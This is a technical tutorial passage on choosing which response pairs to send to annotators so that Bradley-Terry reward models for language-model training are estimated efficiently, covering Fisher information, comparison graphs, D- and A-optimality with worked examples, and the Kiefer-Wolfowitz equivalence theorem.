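# Optimal experimental design for pairwise preference data: D-optimal and A-optimal designs for Bradley-Terry reward estimation

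## From preference labels to an information matrix

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies which observations to take, and how many of each, to get the most precise estimates from a fixed budget. Here the observations are preference labels. To produce one, a human annotator reads two responses that a language model gave to the same prompt and records which is better. A developer uses a large collection of labels to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score, and then uses the scores to train the language model further.

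A language model can cheaply generate as many responses as a developer wants, but labeling them is expensive. Suppose a developer draws eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Each prompt gives 28 pairs, or 28,000 in total, and a budget of 5,000 labels covers less than a fifth of them, so the developer has to choose which pairs to send to annotators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models, Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and total spending at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Some of that money goes to instructions, negotiation and early batches that fail quality checks, regardless of which pairs are chosen. The rest scales with the number of labels.

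The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* state, without a citation, that choosing pairs well can save up to 80% of annotation cost. If that were right, choosing pairs at random would take up to five times as many labels. Whether a gap that large is plausible depends on how much information a single label provides, which can be calculated from the statistical model of the annotator's choice.

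### Preference labels and reward models

Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer. The interface often allows degrees of preference. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but, as Lambert notes, developers still reduce this to a binary signal before they train the reward model. A label is also purely relative, since the annotator picks one response even when both are wrong.

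The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, while another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that political positions change. The label records which answer the annotator preferred, but not by how much.

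The same survey describes the usual training sequence. A developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on human-written demonstrations, fits a reward model to preference labels, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model's responses score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model. Errors in the reward model carry over into the last step, where training can push the language model towards responses that score well only because of those errors. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, but it assumes the same model of how annotators choose.

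To build a reward model, a developer commonly takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final output layer with one that returns a single score. The score is a weighted sum of the response's features, which are the numbers the network computes from the prompt and response just before that layer. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. In practice developers train the whole network, which changes the features too. But if the features are fixed, only the weights are unknown, and the theory of design is exact and easy to write down.

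### The Bradley-Terry model

A link is still missing between scores, which nobody observes, and labels, which somebody does. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses $i$ and $j$ have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99.

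Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to rank chess players from tournament results, and Bradley and Terry arrived at it in 1952 while analysing taste tests of pork from pigs on different feeds (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019, *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*). Both applications compared a fixed list of items. With language models the list is open-ended, because each new prompt brings new responses, so the reward has to be a function that extends to responses nobody has compared.

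A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, whose win probabilities could in principle be unrelated. The Bradley-Terry model generates all of them from 99 free parameters, so a label on one pair can improve the estimate for another. The model makes the strong assumptions that all annotators share one set of rewards, that labels are independent of each other, and that preferences never form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls the model the predominant approach to preference learning and points out that real data may violate it. The calculations that follow assume that the model holds.

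### Designs and the random baseline

The candidate pool is the set of $K$ pairs that annotators could label, indexed by $k = 1, \dots, K$. A design gives each pair a weight $w_k \ge 0$, and the weights sum to one. With a budget of $n$ labels, pair $k$ receives $n w_k$ of them, so a pair with zero weight is left out. A pair with a large weight gets several labels, from different annotators or from the same one.

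The product $n w_k$ is rarely a whole number. *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) follows the standard practice of letting the weights take any real value, which replaces an integer optimization problem with a continuous one. The experimenter then rounds at the end. Rounding hardly matters for a few dozen pairs with hundreds of labels each, but it matters a great deal for a pool of 28,000 pairs and 5,000 labels, because a typical pair gets one label or none.

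Uniform random pairing is the baseline for judging other designs. Every pair in the pool has the same chance of going to an annotator, so $w_k = 1/K$ for all $k$. If the pool contains every pair of $m$ separate items, each weight is $2/(m(m-1))$. A random draw produces counts that vary around these shares, but on average it yields the same information as an exactly equal split. Uniform pairing is attractive because it requires no features or knowledge of the rewards.

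"Uniform" sampling is defined only relative to a pool of candidate pairs. Most preference data pair two responses to the same prompt. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, and random pairing over that wider pool is a different baseline from random pairing within prompts.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

Write $\phi(a)$ for the feature vector of response $a$, with $d$ entries, and let the reward be linear in the features: $r(a) = \theta^\top \phi(a)$, where $\theta$ holds the $d$ unknown weights. The reward difference between responses $a$ and $b$ is then $\theta^\top(\phi(a) - \phi(b))$. Call the vector in brackets the feature difference and write it $x$. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

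$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(\theta^\top x).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the feature difference as the input and the label as the outcome. So nearly everything statisticians know about designing experiments for logistic regression applies to preference data.

Unlike an ordinary logistic regression, this model has no intercept, which would be a constant added to $\theta^\top x$. Any constant in the reward function cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so there is nothing for an intercept to estimate. An intercept would also break the symmetry between the two responses. Swapping $a$ and $b$ turns $x$ into $-x$ and must turn $p$ into $1-p$. The logistic function does this without an intercept, whereas adding one would favour whichever response comes first. Annotators may have such a preference for the first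 response they read. Kahle and colleagues set these order effects aside, but a developer who suspects them can randomise the order on the screen or add a term for position, as sports statisticians do for the home team.

Subtraction also removes any feature that depends only on the prompt. The feature's difference is zero for every pair of responses to the same prompt, so its weight cannot be estimated from such labels, however many are collected. This does not affect the ranking of responses to the same prompt, but a reward model may be well determined within prompts and still give scores that are not comparable across them.

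### The information in a single label

Fisher information measures how much an observation contributes to the estimate of an unknown parameter $\theta$. The Stanford course slides define it as the expected value of the negative second derivative of the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observation. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum, the better we can distinguish the best value of $\theta$ from nearby ones.

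Let $y = 1$ if the first response wins and $y = 0$ if it loses, and write $z = \theta^\top x$ and $p = \sigma(z)$. The log-likelihood of one label is

$$\ell(\theta) = y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Since $\log p = z - \log(1+e^z)$ and $\log(1-p) = -\log(1+e^z)$, this simplifies to

$$\ell(\theta) = yz - \log(1+e^z).$$

Differentiate with respect to $z$. The first term gives $y$ and the second gives $e^z/(1+e^z)$, which is $p$ again. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

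$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = (y - p)\,x.$$

So the label moves the estimate along the feature difference, by an amount proportional to the surprise $y-p$. For the second derivative only $p$ still depends on $\theta$, and the derivative of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$. Hence

$$-\nabla^2 \ell(\theta) = p(1-p)\, x x^\top.$$

The outcome $y$ has dropped out. Taking the expected value therefore changes nothing, and the Fisher information of one label is

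$$I(\theta) = p(1-p)\, x x^\top.$$

We can check the result against the variance of the gradient, since the two must be equal if the model is correct. The only random part of the gradient is $y - p$, whose variance is $p(1-p)$, so the two agree.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the outcome variance, and $xx^\top$, the outer product of the feature difference, is a rank-one $d \times d$ matrix. The information about $\theta$ along any direction $v$ in the space of weights is $p(1-p)(v^\top x)^2$, which is zero when $v$ is orthogonal to $x$. For example, a label on two responses that differ only in length gives information only about the weight on length. Estimating all $d$ weights therefore requires labels on at least $d$ pairs with linearly independent feature differences.

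The outcome variance is largest for an even pair and falls off quickly as one side becomes the favourite:

| Probability that the first response wins | Reward difference | Outcome variance | Labels needed to match one label on an even pair | Standard error of the reward difference from 100 labels on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
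| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 25 | 1.0 |

About 25 labels on a 99-to-1 pair carry the information of one label on an even pair with the same feature difference. A hundred labels on a 99-to-1 pair contain one upset on average, and the developer has to infer the size of the gap from that single event. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player's ability. The table also shows that a pair at 0.7 needs only a fifth more labels than an even one, so a developer loses little by choosing pairs that are roughly balanced.

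When items have features, one weight vector $\theta$ assigns one probability to each feature difference $x$, so two pairs with the same $x$ are equally uneven. The ratio of 25 "with the same feature difference" then compares either two possible values of $\theta$ or two feature differences of equal length that point in different directions. When the items are separate and have no features, every pair has a feature difference of the same length, as shown below, and the ratio applies directly to any two pairs.

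With features, increasing one factor can also reduce the other. For a single feature with weight $\theta = 1$, a feature difference of 1 gives information of $1^2 \times 0.197$, or about 0.20. Doubling the difference to 2 quadruples the squared term but lowers the outcome variance to 0.105, so the information rises to 0.42. Doubling it again to 4 raises the win probability to 0.98, and the information drops to 0.28. Picking the most evenly matched pairs is therefore a poor rule when features are present, because two near-identical responses are evenly matched but their feature difference is close to zero.

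### The information matrix and the precision of the estimate

Independent labels have log-likelihoods that add up, and so do their second derivatives. Weighting each pair by its share of the labels gives the information matrix of a design:

$$M(w, \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(1-p_k)\, x_k x_k^\top .$$

The matrix $M$ is the average information per label, so $n$ labels spread according to the weights carry $nM$. Under uniform random pairing, $M$ is the unweighted average of the single-pair matrices over the pool. To improve on this, a designer changes the weights $w_k$, since the pool fixes the feature differences and the annotators determine the probabilities $p_k$. Comparing the resulting matrices requires a scalar criterion, such as the determinant (D-optimality) or the trace of the inverse (A-optimality). The $p_k$ also depend on the rewards that the labels are meant to estimate.

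The matrix matters because of its inverse. The usual way to fit a Bradley-Terry model is maximum likelihood, which picks the $\hat\theta$ that makes the observed labels most probable. For large $n$ this estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value, with covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx (nM)^{-1}.$$

The standard errors in the table come from the simplest case, with one pair and one unknown difference, where the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. More generally, the estimated reward difference between two responses with feature difference $x_0$ has variance $x_0^\top (nM)^{-1} x_0$, which halves when the number of labels $n$ doubles. This formula also applies to pairs that no annotator has seen, and a developer can use it to predict, before paying for any labels, how precisely a design will estimate the reward differences of interest.

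The classical argument for the approximation holds the number of parameters fixed and lets $n$ grow. It also assumes that the model is correct, that the labels are independent, that $M$ is invertible, and that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier labels. Liu and colleagues explain why preference data for language models fit most of these conditions poorly. Developers often collect labels adaptively, annotators differ from each other, and developers need to estimate a function over all prompts and responses rather than a short list of scores. The number of parameters is also a concern. A reward model with 4,096 features and 50,000 labels has only about 12 labels per weight, while the theory assumes a great many.

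*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys sharper results for separate items. Simons and Yao showed in 1999 that approximate normality still holds as the number of items grows without limit, provided that every item is compared with every other. Later work extended this to sparse random comparisons, in which each item is compared with only a small and slowly growing number of others. When the comparisons do not come from such a random scheme, the available proofs usually also require that no item has vastly more comparisons than another.

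The approximation can fail in small samples. In 100 labels on a 99-to-1 pair, the favourite wins every time with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference is then infinite, and the standard error of 1.0 is meaningless. The common remedy is a prior, or equivalently a penalty on large weights. Stanford's textbook chapter *Action* puts a standard normal prior on the weights, which adds the identity matrix to the summed information. The sum is then always invertible, but the prior pulls the estimates towards zero. With many labels the prior has little effect, and $(nM)^{-1}$ also approximates the covariance of the Bayesian posterior.

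### Separate items and the comparison graph

Often the items have no features. For example, a developer may want to rank twelve models or score a fixed set of responses, with a separate reward for each. This is the original Bradley-Terry setting, and it fits the same formula if item $i$ has a feature vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The weights $\theta$ are then the rewards. The feature difference of a pair has $+1$ for one item, $-1$ for the other and zeros elsewhere, so it has the same length for every pair, and some pairs are more informative than others only because their outcome variance is higher.

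The design defines a comparison graph, with a vertex for each item and an edge for each pair that receives labels. The edge between $i$ and $j$ has the value $c_{ij} = w_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, its share of the labels times its outcome variance. When the single-pair matrices are added up, the entry of $M$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $-c_{ij}$, and the diagonal entry for item $i$ is the sum of the values of all edges that meet at $i$. This makes $M$ the Laplacian of the weighted graph. Röttger and colleagues base their whole treatment of design on this identity because it lets them use results about graphs to answer questions about precision.

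Take three responses A, B and C with rewards 2.2, 0 and 0. A beats each of the others with probability 0.9, and B and C are even. Uniform random pairing gives each pair a third of the labels, so the edges have values 0.03, 0.03 and 0.083, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.060 & -0.030 & -0.030 \\ -0.030 & 0.113 & -0.083 \\ -0.030 & -0.083 & 0.113 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $M$ sums to zero, as in any Laplacian, so $M$ has no inverse. This happens because the model's probabilities depend only on reward differences. Adding 5 to all three rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of labels can distinguish rewards of 2.2, 0 and 0 from rewards of 7.2, 5 and 5. Only the differences can be estimated, which in statistical terms means that the rewards are identifiable only up to a common additive constant.

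The cure is a convention. One option is to fix the reward of a chosen item at zero, which amounts to deleting its row and column from $M$. Another is to centre the rewards so that they sum to zero. Fixing C at zero leaves a $2 \times 2$ matrix whose inverse is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix} 19.2 & 5.1 \\ 5.1 & 10.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With 300 labels, the variance of A's reward relative to C is $19.2/300 = 0.064$, so its standard error is 0.25. The standard error of B's reward relative to C is 0.18. The 100 labels on A against C would by themselves give a standard error of 0.33 for A's reward relative to C. The full set gives a smaller error because the labels on A against B and on B against C together also provide information about the difference between A and C.

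The estimated difference between any two items and its standard error are the same under both conventions. The variance of each individual reward changes, because "the reward of A" means A relative to C under one convention and A relative to the average under the other. Fang and colleagues report a recommendation to use centring because it gives the smallest variances. The choice affects any criterion that averages the variances of individual rewards.

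A convention removes only one ambiguity, and a badly chosen design can create more. Suppose annotators compare items within each of two groups but never compare an item from one group with an item from the other. Then adding a constant to all the rewards in one group leaves every observed probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine which group is better. The comparison graph must be connected, meaning that a path of compared pairs joins any two items. Kirchhoff's theorem gives the same condition in terms of $M$. If we delete one row and the matching column of $M$, the determinant of the remaining matrix equals a sum over the graph's spanning trees, which are the sets of edges that link all the items without forming a loop. A disconnected graph has no spanning trees, so this determinant is zero.

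Connecting $m$ items takes at least $m-1$ pairs. For 1,000 items the minimum is 999, but a random graph becomes connected only at around 3,450 pairs, by the threshold that Fang and colleagues quote. At 1,500 random pairs, an average of three comparisons per item, about 50 items will have no comparisons. The most basic advantage of a planned design over a random one is that it can connect all the items with fewer pairs, and this requires no knowledge of the rewards.

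A connected comparison graph makes the rewards identifiable, but whether their estimates are finite also depends on the outcomes of the comparisons. If an item wins every comparison, its estimated reward is infinite, because raising that reward always makes the data more probable. Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. A designer can guarantee a connected graph in advance but can only make Ford's condition likely, by including enough closely matched pairs for upsets to occur.

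Features relax the requirement that the comparison graph be connected. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the graph over all responses has one component per prompt, and if each response had a separate reward, nothing would link the components. A shared weight vector $\theta$ links them, because a label on one prompt helps estimate the weights that score responses to every other prompt. The design must then choose pairs whose feature differences together span every direction in which the pool's responses differ.

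## Choosing a criterion: D-optimality, A-optimality and the alternatives

Many designs give an invertible information matrix, which guarantees only that the labels can determine the parameters. A developer still has to find the most precise of these designs. This would be easy with one unknown parameter, because information would be a single number, but with several, one design can be more precise than another about some reward differences and less precise about others.

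### Why two designs can be hard to rank

Suppose that responses A, B and C have equal rewards, so that every pair has an outcome variance of 0.25, and fix C's reward at zero. Uniform random pairing gives each pair a third of the labels. A star design, named after the shape of its comparison graph, gives half of the labels to A against C, half to B against C and none to A against B. The inverses of the two information matrices are

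$$M_{\text{uniform}}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{star}}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by the number of labels $n$ gives the covariance of the estimates. Both designs estimate A relative to C, and B relative to C, with variance $8/n$. For A relative to B, the variance is $8/n$ under uniform pairing and $16/n$ under the star. But for the average of A and B relative to C, it is $6/n$ under uniform pairing and $4/n$ under the star. Which design is better depends on which of these quantities the developer needs.

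A design with matrix $M_1$ is at least as precise as one with matrix $M_2$ for every linear combination of the parameters if $v^\top (M_1 - M_2) v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. This relation, called the Loewner order, is only a partial order, and it rarely ranks two designs with the same budget because adding labels to one pair means taking them from another. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) therefore treats reducing the matrix to a single number as unavoidable, and each way of reducing it expresses a different goal.

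### D-optimality and A-optimality

The two most common criteria are easiest to understand from the confidence region. For large $n$, the region for $\theta$ is the ellipsoid

$$\{\theta : n\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top M\, (\theta - \hat\theta) \le q\},$$

where $q$ depends only on the confidence level and the number of parameters $d$. The axes of the ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of $M$. If the eigenvalues are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the axes have half-lengths $\sqrt{q/(n\lambda_i)}$, so a direction with a lot of information has a short axis.

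A D-optimal design maximises the determinant,

$$\det M(w) = \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_d .$$

The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$, so a D-optimal design has the smallest confidence region at every confidence level. Maximising $\log\det M$ gives the same design and is more convenient in calculations.

An A-optimal design minimises the trace of the inverse, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries:

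$$\operatorname{tr} M(w)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{\lambda_d}.$$

The diagonal entries are $n$ times the variances of the individual estimates, so minimising the trace minimises the average variance. Geometrically, this minimises the sum of the ellipsoid's squared axis lengths (Idais, 2019, *Locally optimal designs for generalized linear models*). The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes it as shrinking the box that encloses the ellipsoid. The box's sides are proportional to the standard errors, so the trace is proportional to the square of the box's diagonal.

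D-optimality minimizes the product of the variances along the axes of the confidence ellipsoid, while A-optimality minimizes their sum, so the two criteria can disagree when an ellipsoid is long and thin. For example, if one design has variances of 1 and 1 and another has 0.1 and 8, the second is better by the D-criterion, with a product of 0.8 instead of 1, but about four times worse by the A-criterion, with a sum of 8.1 instead of 2.

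*Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) gives a case where the choice of criterion matters for separate items. The paper studies experiments that compare treatments in small blocks. With blocks of two, the mathematics is the same as for Bradley-Terry designs with equal rewards. If the comparison graph is a tree, meaning it has just enough pairs to connect the items, all trees are equally good under D-optimality, but the star is best under A-optimality. For example, suppose nine pairs connect ten items and the labels are split equally among the pairs. A chain and a star have the same determinant because each graph has exactly one spanning tree. But the variance of an estimated reward difference is proportional to the number of pairs on the path between the two items. This number averages 3.7 in the chain and 1.8 in the star, so the chain's average variance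 is about twice as large.

Huan and colleagues point out that maximising $\operatorname{tr} M$, the total information, is not equivalent to minimising $\operatorname{tr} M^{-1}$. For pairwise labels, the trace of $M$ is the weighted average of $p_k(1-p_k)\lVert x_k\rVert^2$, where $\lVert x_k\rVert$ is the length of the feature difference. Putting every label on the single pair with the highest value of this product therefore maximises the trace, but it gives no information about any other direction.

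### The worst direction, the worst pair and chosen errors

E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. This minimises the longest axis of the ellipsoid and, equivalently, the variance of $v^\top\hat\theta$ for the worst unit vector $v$. In the three-item example with C fixed at zero, the eigenvalues are 1/12 and 1/4 under uniform pairing, and both are 1/8 under the star. The star is E-optimal, even though it never compares A with B. Uniform pairing is least precise in the direction of the sum of A's and B's rewards, which no single comparison measures.

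G-optimality minimises the largest variance of an estimated reward difference, considering only pairs in the pool. This variance is $x^\top M^{-1} x$ divided by $n$. For the star, the largest value of $x^\top M^{-1} x$ is 16, which occurs for the pair A and B. For uniform pairing it is 8, which is optimal.

A developer who knows which reward differences matter can specify them directly. Give each difference $x_j$ an importance $v_j$ and collect them in a matrix $W = \sum_j v_j x_j x_j^\top$. Then

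$$\operatorname{tr}(W M^{-1}) = \sum_j v_j\, x_j^\top M^{-1} x_j ,$$

which is the weighted sum of the variances of those differences. This is the weighted A-criterion, which Huan and colleagues list as L-optimality. *CVXSADes* (2024), a paper on an algorithm for finding designs, uses the same form to treat several criteria at once. Setting $W$ to the identity matrix gives ordinary A-optimality. A single difference gives c-optimality, and averaging $xx^\top$ over a population of pairs gives I-optimality, also known as V-optimality, which minimises the average prediction variance. The differences in $W$ need not belong to the candidate pool. They can, for instance, come from the responses that the language model is expected to produce after training.

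### Efficiency and the number of labels

A criterion value such as a determinant of 1/48 means little by itself. Dividing by the best attainable value gives an efficiency. If $w^*$ is the optimal design for the criterion in question,

$$\text{D-efficiency} = \left(\frac{\det M(w)}{\det M(w^*)}\right)^{1/d}, \qquad \text{A-efficiency} = \frac{\operatorname{tr} M(w^*)^{-1}}{\operatorname{tr} M(w)^{-1}}.$$

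The $d$th root in the D-efficiency converts the ratio of determinants into a ratio of label counts. With $n$ labels, the information matrix is $nM$ and its determinant is $n^d \det M$. A design $w$ with $n$ labels matches the determinant of the optimal design $w^*$ with $n^*$ labels when $n^d \det M(w) = (n^*)^d \det M(w^*)$, so $n^*/n$ equals the D-efficiency. The A-criterion needs no root because doubling the labels halves the trace of the covariance.

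A design with efficiency $e$ therefore needs $1/e$ times as many labels as the optimal design. At an efficiency of 0.8, that means 6,250 labels instead of 5,000, or 25% more. The saving of up to 80% claimed in the Stanford slides would put the efficiency of random pairing as low as 0.2. Comparing determinants without taking the root greatly exaggerates the differences between designs when there are many parameters. With 100 parameters, a design whose determinant is two ten-billionths of the maximum still has a D-efficiency of 0.8.

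### Changing the units or the reference item

A reward function can be written with different parameters and still give the same rewards. Let $\eta = B\theta$ for an invertible matrix $B$. To keep the rewards unchanged, the feature difference $x$ must become $B^{-\top}x$, so the information matrix becomes $B^{-\top} M B^{-1}$, with determinant

$$\det M_\eta = \frac{\det M}{(\det B)^2}.$$

The factor $(\det B)^2$ is the same for every design, so the D-optimal design does not change. D-efficiencies do not change either. For the A-criterion, however,

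$$\operatorname{tr} M_\eta^{-1} = \operatorname{tr}(B M^{-1} B^\top) = \operatorname{tr}(B^\top B\, M^{-1}).$$

This is a weighted A-criterion with $W = B^\top B$. Rotating the parameters has no effect because $B^\top B$ is then the identity matrix, but changing the units of one feature alters the weights and usually the optimal design.

Changing a feature's units can greatly change the A- and E-optimal designs. In a pool of two evenly matched pairs, where one pair differs by 1 in the first feature only and the other differs by 1 in the second feature only, all the criteria above split the labels equally. If the second feature is recorded in units ten times as large, its difference becomes 0.1, although the responses and annotators are the same. By Idais's formulas for models without an intercept, the D-optimal design still splits the labels equally, but the A-optimal design gives the second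 pair 91% of them and the E-optimal design gives it 99%.

The features inside a language model have no natural units, so an A-optimal design for their raw weights depends partly on how the network scales its activations. Standardising the features first still leaves the choice of scale arbitrary. It is better to build $W$ from reward differences, because their variances do not depend on how the features are expressed. The resulting weighted A-criterion is therefore also invariant, as is G-optimality.

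#### The example with three equal items

Choosing a reference item is also a linear change of parameters. Let $s$ be the share of labels for A against C, $t$ the share for B against C, and $u$ the share for A against B, with $s+t+u=1$. If the rewards are equal and C is fixed at zero,

$$M = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} s+u & -u \\ -u & t+u \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = \frac{Q}{16}, \qquad Q = st + su + tu .$$

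The factor of 1/4 does not affect the best shares. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) notes that, under the standard criteria, multiplying every information matrix by the same constant leaves the optimal design unchanged.

For D-optimality we maximise $Q$. Since the shares sum to one, $Q = \tfrac12(1 - s^2 - t^2 - u^2)$. The sum of squares is smallest when the shares are equal, so the D-optimal design gives each pair one third. Kahle and colleagues prove that relabelling the items, including the reference, maps D-optimal designs to D-optimal designs, so this result does not depend on the choice of C as the reference.

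For A-optimality with C fixed, invert the matrix:

$$M^{-1} = \frac{4}{Q}\begin{pmatrix} t+u & u \\ u & s+u \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \operatorname{tr} M^{-1} = \frac{4(s+t+2u)}{Q}.$$

The criterion is convex and treats A and B alike, so there is an optimum with $s=t$ and $u = 1-2s$. Substituting gives

$$\operatorname{tr} M^{-1} = \frac{8(1-s)}{s(2-3s)},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $3s^2 - 6s + 2 = 0$. The root that lies between 0 and 1/2 is $s = 1 - 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.423$. Each comparison with C thus gets about 42.3% of the labels and A against B gets the remaining 15.5%. The trace is 14.9, down from 16 under uniform pairing. Labels on A against B still help, but they are worth less when only the differences from C count.

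With centred rewards, all three items enter the criterion. The variances of the centred rewards add up to one third of the summed variances of the three pairwise differences, which are

$$\frac{4(t+u)}{Q} + \frac{4(s+u)}{Q} + \frac{4(s+t)}{Q} = \frac{8}{Q}.$$

The criterion is then $8/(3Q)$. Minimising it means maximising $Q$, as for D-optimality, so the A-optimal design is uniform again.

| Design (A–C, B–C, A–B) | D-efficiency | A-efficiency, C fixed at zero | A-efficiency, centred rewards |
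|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| A-optimal for fixed C: 42.3%, 42.3%, 15.5% | 0.96 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Star: 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Both versions of A-optimality are legitimate. If C is already in use and A and B are candidates to replace it, the developer may need only the differences from C. But if C is the reference only because it came last in the list, fixing it at zero distorts the design for no reason. Centring avoids this by averaging the variance over all pairs, which is also how Bailey and Cameron define A-optimality.

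### The equivalence theorem

In larger problems nobody can solve for the weights by hand, so developers need a way to check whether a design that a computer has produced is optimal. Kiefer and Wolfowitz, in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, published in 1960, supplied the test for D-optimality, and later authors extended it to other criteria. Applied to pairwise labels, a design with an invertible matrix $M$ is D-optimal if and only if

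$$p_k(1-p_k)\, x_k^\top M^{-1} x_k \le d \quad \text{for every pair } k \text{ in the pool},$$

where $d$ is the number of free parameters. It is A-optimal if and only if

$$p_k(1-p_k)\, x_k^\top M^{-2} x_k \le \operatorname{tr} M^{-1} \quad \text{for every pair } k.$$

In both cases, equality holds for every pair that receives labels. The test requires computing one number for each pair, including the pairs that the design leaves out, but does not require comparing the design with others.

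The proof rests on what happens when a small share $\varepsilon$ of the labels moves to pair $k$ and all other weights shrink in proportion. Write $M_k = p_k(1-p_k)x_k x_k^\top$ for the information in one label on that pair. The new matrix is $(1-\varepsilon)M + \varepsilon M_k$, and the rate at which the log determinant changes at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(M^{-1}(M_k - M)\big) = p_k(1-p_k)\, x_k^\top M^{-1} x_k - d .$$

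If this rate is positive for any pair, moving a small share of the labels to that pair increases the determinant, so the design is not optimal. Conversely, suppose the rate is zero or negative for every pair. Any competing design is a mixture of single pairs, and the rate of change towards it is the corresponding weighted average of these rates, so it cannot be positive. Because $\log\det M$ is a concave function of the weights, a design that no small step improves is the best overall. Averaging the left-hand side of the D-condition with the design's own weights gives $\operatorname{tr}(M^{-1}M) = d$. Since no pair's value exceeds $d$, every pair with positive weight must have a value of exactly $d$.

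The same argument applies to A-optimality, except that the function is convex and is minimised. The rate of change of $\operatorname{tr} M^{-1}$ towards pair $k$ is $\operatorname{tr} M^{-1} - p_k(1-p_k)x_k^\top M^{-2} x_k$, which is nonnegative for every pair at the optimum.

Silvey's 1980 textbook on optimal design develops the theory from these directional derivatives, and Kahle and colleagues take their Bradley-Terry version from it. Pukelsheim's book, which Huan and colleagues describe as a comprehensive framework for linear models, uses convex analysis.

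In the three-item example, uniform pairing gives $0.25 \times 8 = 2$ for every pair, which equals the number of free parameters, so the design is D-optimal. For the A-criterion with C fixed, the left-hand side is 20 for each comparison with C and 8 for A against B, while $\operatorname{tr} M^{-1}$ is 16. Uniform pairing therefore fails the test, and labels should move from A against B to the comparisons with C. With 42.3% of labels on each comparison with C and 15.5% on A against B, all three values equal the trace, which falls to 14.9.

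A design that fails the theorem's inequalities may still be efficient enough to use. *Differential evolution variants for Searching D- and A-optimal designs* (2022) uses the theorem to put a lower bound on D-efficiency without knowing the optimal design. In a simple version of this bound, the D-efficiency is at least $d$ divided by the largest left-hand side. The A-efficiency is at least $\operatorname{tr} M^{-1}$ divided by the largest value in the A-optimality condition. For uniform pairing with C fixed, this gives $16/20 = 0.8$, compared with a true A-efficiency of 0.93. These bounds are especially useful after rounding, because the theorem applies to real-valued weights and a design with whole numbers of labels will usually violate the inequalities slightly.

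The "two extremum problems" in the 1960 title are D- and G-optimality. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) explains that in ordinary regression, where every observation has the same noise, a D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance. The equivalence is different for preference labels because the D-condition contains the factor $p(1-p)$. The predicted win probability has a variance of approximately $\{p(1-p)\}^2\, x^\top M^{-1} x / n$. Dividing this by the outcome variance of one label, $p(1-p)$, gives the left-hand side of the D-condition divided by $n$. A D-optimal design therefore minimises the largest ratio, across pairs, of the predicted probability's variance to the variance of one label on that pair. When the rewards are unequal, it need not minimise the largest variance of a reward difference.

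### Matching the criterion to the aim

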